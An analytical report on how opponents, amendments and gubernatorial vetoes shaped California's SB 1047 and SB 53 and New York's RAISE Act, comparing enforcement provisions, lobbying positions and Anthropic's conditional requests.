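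Meta seems to have thought the bill could not be fixed. A week before the committee vote, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, called it "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He was mainly worried about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta declined to discuss the amendments.

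Andreessen Horowitz objected to regulating models at all, as opposed to the people who misuse them, so removing the perjury provision could not resolve its objection. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* quotes Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, warning of "rippling consequences" if other states copied California.

The trade groups also kept up their opposition:

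- On August 22, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal work.
- On August 23, a coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, acknowledged the recent amendments but argued that the bill's effects went "far beyond 'Big Tech'".
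- On August 28, eight groups asked Newsom for a veto. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) names them, and they include NetChoice, TechFreedom and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

One amendment drew a new complaint from opponents. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, the same eight groups objected that the public computing cluster, which they had liked, was now "a mere feasibility study".

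Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on the day of the committee vote. They said they would support a veto if the bill passed "in its current form". They cannot have been judging the amended text, because Wicks said at the hearing that it would not be available until the following Monday.

Some critics thought the amendments had weakened an already weak bill. Casey Mock of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, called the accountability measures "too performative" for the work they would impose on companies. A commentary in Tech Policy Press claimed that tech and business lobbying had forced Wiener to "effectively erase SB 1047's enforcement mechanisms". This was an exaggeration, since the final text still allowed injunctions against any violation and large penalties after harm.

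### Newsom's veto message

In his message, Newsom (2024) did not object to any of SB 1047's enforcement clauses. He did not mention the attorney general, injunctions or the size of the penalties, and perjury was no longer in the bill. His comments on enforcement were supportive. He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" that were "clear and enforceable".

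He objected to the bill's scope. SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, and he thought smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do.

If those were the governor's real reasons, opponents defeated the bill without winning the argument over any enforcement clause. The training-cost penalty, for example, survived every amendment in some form and failed only because he vetoed the whole bill. It also follows that the August concessions did not address his objections. He might have vetoed a version with perjury and broader penalties and given the same stated reasons.

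The opponents' argument about scope probably had some effect. In 2025, three trade groups recalled that they had argued in the SB 1047 debate that small companies can build risky models too, which is very close to what Newsom wrote.

Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that his message left out. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". She had just lost, and she gave no evidence of what anyone had said to the governor. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later is better evidence. That law also selects models by computing power and adds a test of company revenue, so it moved further from the approach he had asked for.

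SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did, and this very likely played some part in Governor Newsom's decision to sign it after vetoing SB 1047. It also differs in two other ways that his defenders could cite. It followed the report of his own expert group, and it requires a state department to recommend better definitions every year from 2027.

Wiener complained that he would have welcomed the governor's input "when there was time to make changes to the bill". He had already sought it in July, when Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, quoted him as saying that his team was in contact with the administration and "would love for the governor to provide feedback". Wiener therefore made his concessions to companies that had told him what they wanted, but the governor, who alone could veto the bill, apparently had not done so.

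### What opponents got from SB 53

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 13 ways in which the legislature had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". No comparable document exists for SB 1047 or the RAISE Act. Besides lowering the top fine and excusing reasonable statements made in good faith, the legislature made four changes that weakened enforcement:

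- The independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- Several kinds of safety incident became reportable only if they had caused actual harm.
- The attorney general lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covers.
- Contractors lost the whistleblower protection that employees kept.

The committee's phrase is strong evidence that these were concessions, but it describes the whole list and does not link any item to a particular group. At least one item did not give the main trade groups what they wanted. The amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, but the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet had argued against using company size as a criterion at all.

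The amendments were probably concessions meant to avoid a second veto, or at least to quiet the groups that might ask for one. The bill did not need them to win votes in the legislature, since the Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0 and the committee had approved the bill 10 to 0.

| Group | Position in September 2025 | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support | No further changes |
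| California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet | Oppose unless amended | Smaller penalties, 60 days to correct violations, more flexible incident reporting, no special whistleblower rules, coverage based on a model's risk |
| Insights Association | Oppose unless amended | Not given |
| Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose | Not given |
| Business Software Association, Consumer Technology Association, Los Angeles County Business Federation | Oppose | Not given |

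The requests come from the committee's analysis, which quotes only two letters at length. Google, Meta and OpenAI do not appear among the registered positions, but OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, and trade groups often speak for large companies.

Anthropic wrote that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". In supporting the bill, it also argued that without a law, developers would face growing competitive pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

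The three trade groups thanked Wiener for the September amendments but remained opposed. The signed law contains none of the main changes they still wanted. It gives companies no time to correct a violation before the state can sue, keeps the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and includes special protections for whistleblowers. The groups had evidently won more before September than afterwards, but the analysis does not show how. It mentions an earlier letter, from July 12, without quoting it.

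They also appear to have stopped fighting pre-harm enforcement itself. In the letter the committee quoted, they wanted the state to focus on "material failures to comply" rather than technical errors. They did not ask it to wait until someone was hurt. A company has much less reason to fear an early lawsuit when it writes its own rules and faces a $1 million fine.

### Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act

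New York's legislature weakened the RAISE Act before Governor Hochul became involved. When Bores introduced the bill, he wrote that AI companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. The bill that passed in June 2025 no longer included the third-party review or the employee protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Bores's office believed existing labor law covered most of what the whistleblower section did. If so, the removal of that section may not count as a victory for opponents.

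Hochul then proposed to replace nearly the whole bill with text that City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes as almost word for word California's SB 53. The article says that she initially treated this as her best offer, and MultiState adds that she reportedly threatened a veto if the legislature refused. The sponsors could not accept such a weak bill, and the talks stalled for a while.

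The legislators eventually won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the stricter wording on safety plans and the new state office. The deadline also applies when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while Hochul's text required a report only once an incident had definitely occurred.

The higher fine for repeat violations was probably another gain. SB 53 has no separate maximum for repeat violations, so if Hochul's proposal copied SB 53, the higher fine must have been added during the talks. City & State does not mention the addition.

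The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models, which was the strongest ground for a lawsuit before any harm occurred. They also lost the test based on computing costs, which would have covered well-funded startups with little revenue, as well as some Chinese developers. The final version also leaves out "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one.

It is much less clear who persuaded Hochul. City & State names no company or lobbyist that took part in the negotiations. Gounardes said that "tech and venture capital" had been trying to "literally write their own AI safety laws for us", but he was defending a compromise and had reason to describe his opponents as powerful. Before the bill passed, trade groups had publicly attacked its audits, fines and vague duties. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and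 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress. The fund argued that state laws like his would create a patchwork and slow American AI development. This shows that the industry wanted a weaker law, but it does not establish that Hochul acted for that reason.

Industry may not have needed to persuade Hochul of much. City & State writes that California had changed SB 53 significantly "at the behest of" AI developers. Hochul started from that text, so she brought those concessions to New York, including the low fines and the narrower list of incidents.

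### Anthropic's conditional offer

In July 2024 Anthropic told the Appropriations Committee that it would support SB 1047 if the legislature made all the amendments Anthropic had proposed, and that it "may or may not" do so if the legislature made only some of them. The final text of SB 1047 met some of Anthropic's requests, and SB 53 met nearly all of the rest a year later.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, signed |
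|---|---|---|
| Keep pre-harm enforcement only for protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Penalties narrower than requested, injunctions broader | Close to the request |
| Remove perjury | Yes | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though a supervisory board stayed and grew from five members to nine | Yes |
| Drop the rules on uniform prices for computing power and models | Yes | Yes |
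| Drop customer checks by operators of large computing clusters | No | Yes |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, instead of 72 hours | No | Yes |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly | Yes |

A "yes" for SB 53 means only that the law has the feature Anthropic wanted. SB 53 was a new bill, and nobody has shown that its drafters worked from Anthropic's earlier letter.

Outright opponents had less effect on the wording of SB 1047. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* asked legislators to make "substantial changes" or withdraw the bill. It objected to the limited duty exemption, which the Assembly privacy committee soon removed, and to criminal liability, which was dropped in August, but it proposed no replacement text. Andrew Ng told Goldman that he had given Wiener feedback by phone and did not feel the later changes addressed it.

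Wiener said he preferred to deal with people who offered amendments. He praised industry representatives who had "not just taken a hard no position", and said he had adopted some of their suggestions. This was sensible bargaining, since someone who will oppose a bill whatever it contains has nothing to offer in return for amendments. Dan Hendrycks, whose organization helped sponsor the bill, thought venture capitalists would fight it "irrespective of its content".

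Still, the opponents got the veto they had asked for in 2024. Wiener's concessions earned him a letter in which Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the letter did not prevent the veto. A conditional offer seems to have been the better way to change a clause. It is doubtful that it was also the better way to influence the final outcome, because the companies that refused to bargain in 2024 also ended up with the milder law of 2025.

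Anthropic's influence is difficult to separate from everyone else's. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had complained about the perjury provision much more loudly than Anthropic, which listed it among its "minor changes". Wiener may have removed the provision to satisfy all three.

### Other explanations

Wiener may have given up the clauses he valued least. KQED quoted him that August as saying "I would not agree to amendments that would make it weak", and in his press release he treated both perjury and the Frontier Model Division as dispensable. He kept the audits, the 72-hour deadline and the percentages in the penalty clause. But a politician who has just lost a provision has good reason to call it unimportant. The explanation also fits poorly with the loss of penalties before harm, which were the state's simplest way to punish a company for ignoring its own safety protocol.

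Misdescription better explains the defeat of the perjury clause. Wiener's office said that opponents had misrepresented it, and the most widely repeated claim about it, that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, was false. A clause that needs so much explaining is a political liability for its author even if he is right. But there was also a serious case against making officers swear to uncertain forecasts, and Anthropic asked for the clause to be changed without repeating the false claim.

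Wiener's mistake may have made the other concession easier. In July he had said, wrongly, that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. If he believed this, limiting penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk would have seemed to him like a clarification. This is speculation about what he believed, though Calvin's summary did say that the amendment "clarifies and narrows the scope of liability".

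The threat of a veto is a plausible explanation for changes to SB 53, since Newsom had rejected its predecessor a year earlier and the bill already had overwhelming support in the legislature. But it does not explain every cut. The committee noted that the audits matched the emphasis on independent evaluation in the report by Newsom's own experts, so removing them took the bill further from that report's advice.

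Federal preemption, meaning a national law or policy that overrides state rules, is a weak explanation for what happened in California. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws in July 2025, two months before Wiener narrowed SB 53. The threat of preemption had returned by December, when President Trump signed his order against state AI regulation shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Matching California may have seemed safer, because two similar laws are harder to attack as a patchwork. Hochul presented the law as defiance of the federal government, writing that it "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". City & State does not report when she made her first proposal, so it is unclear whether the order came first.

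In New York, Governor Hochul's veto power is enough to explain most of the outcome. Both houses had passed a much stronger bill, but unless they could override a veto, they needed her signature, and she would sign only something close to SB 53.
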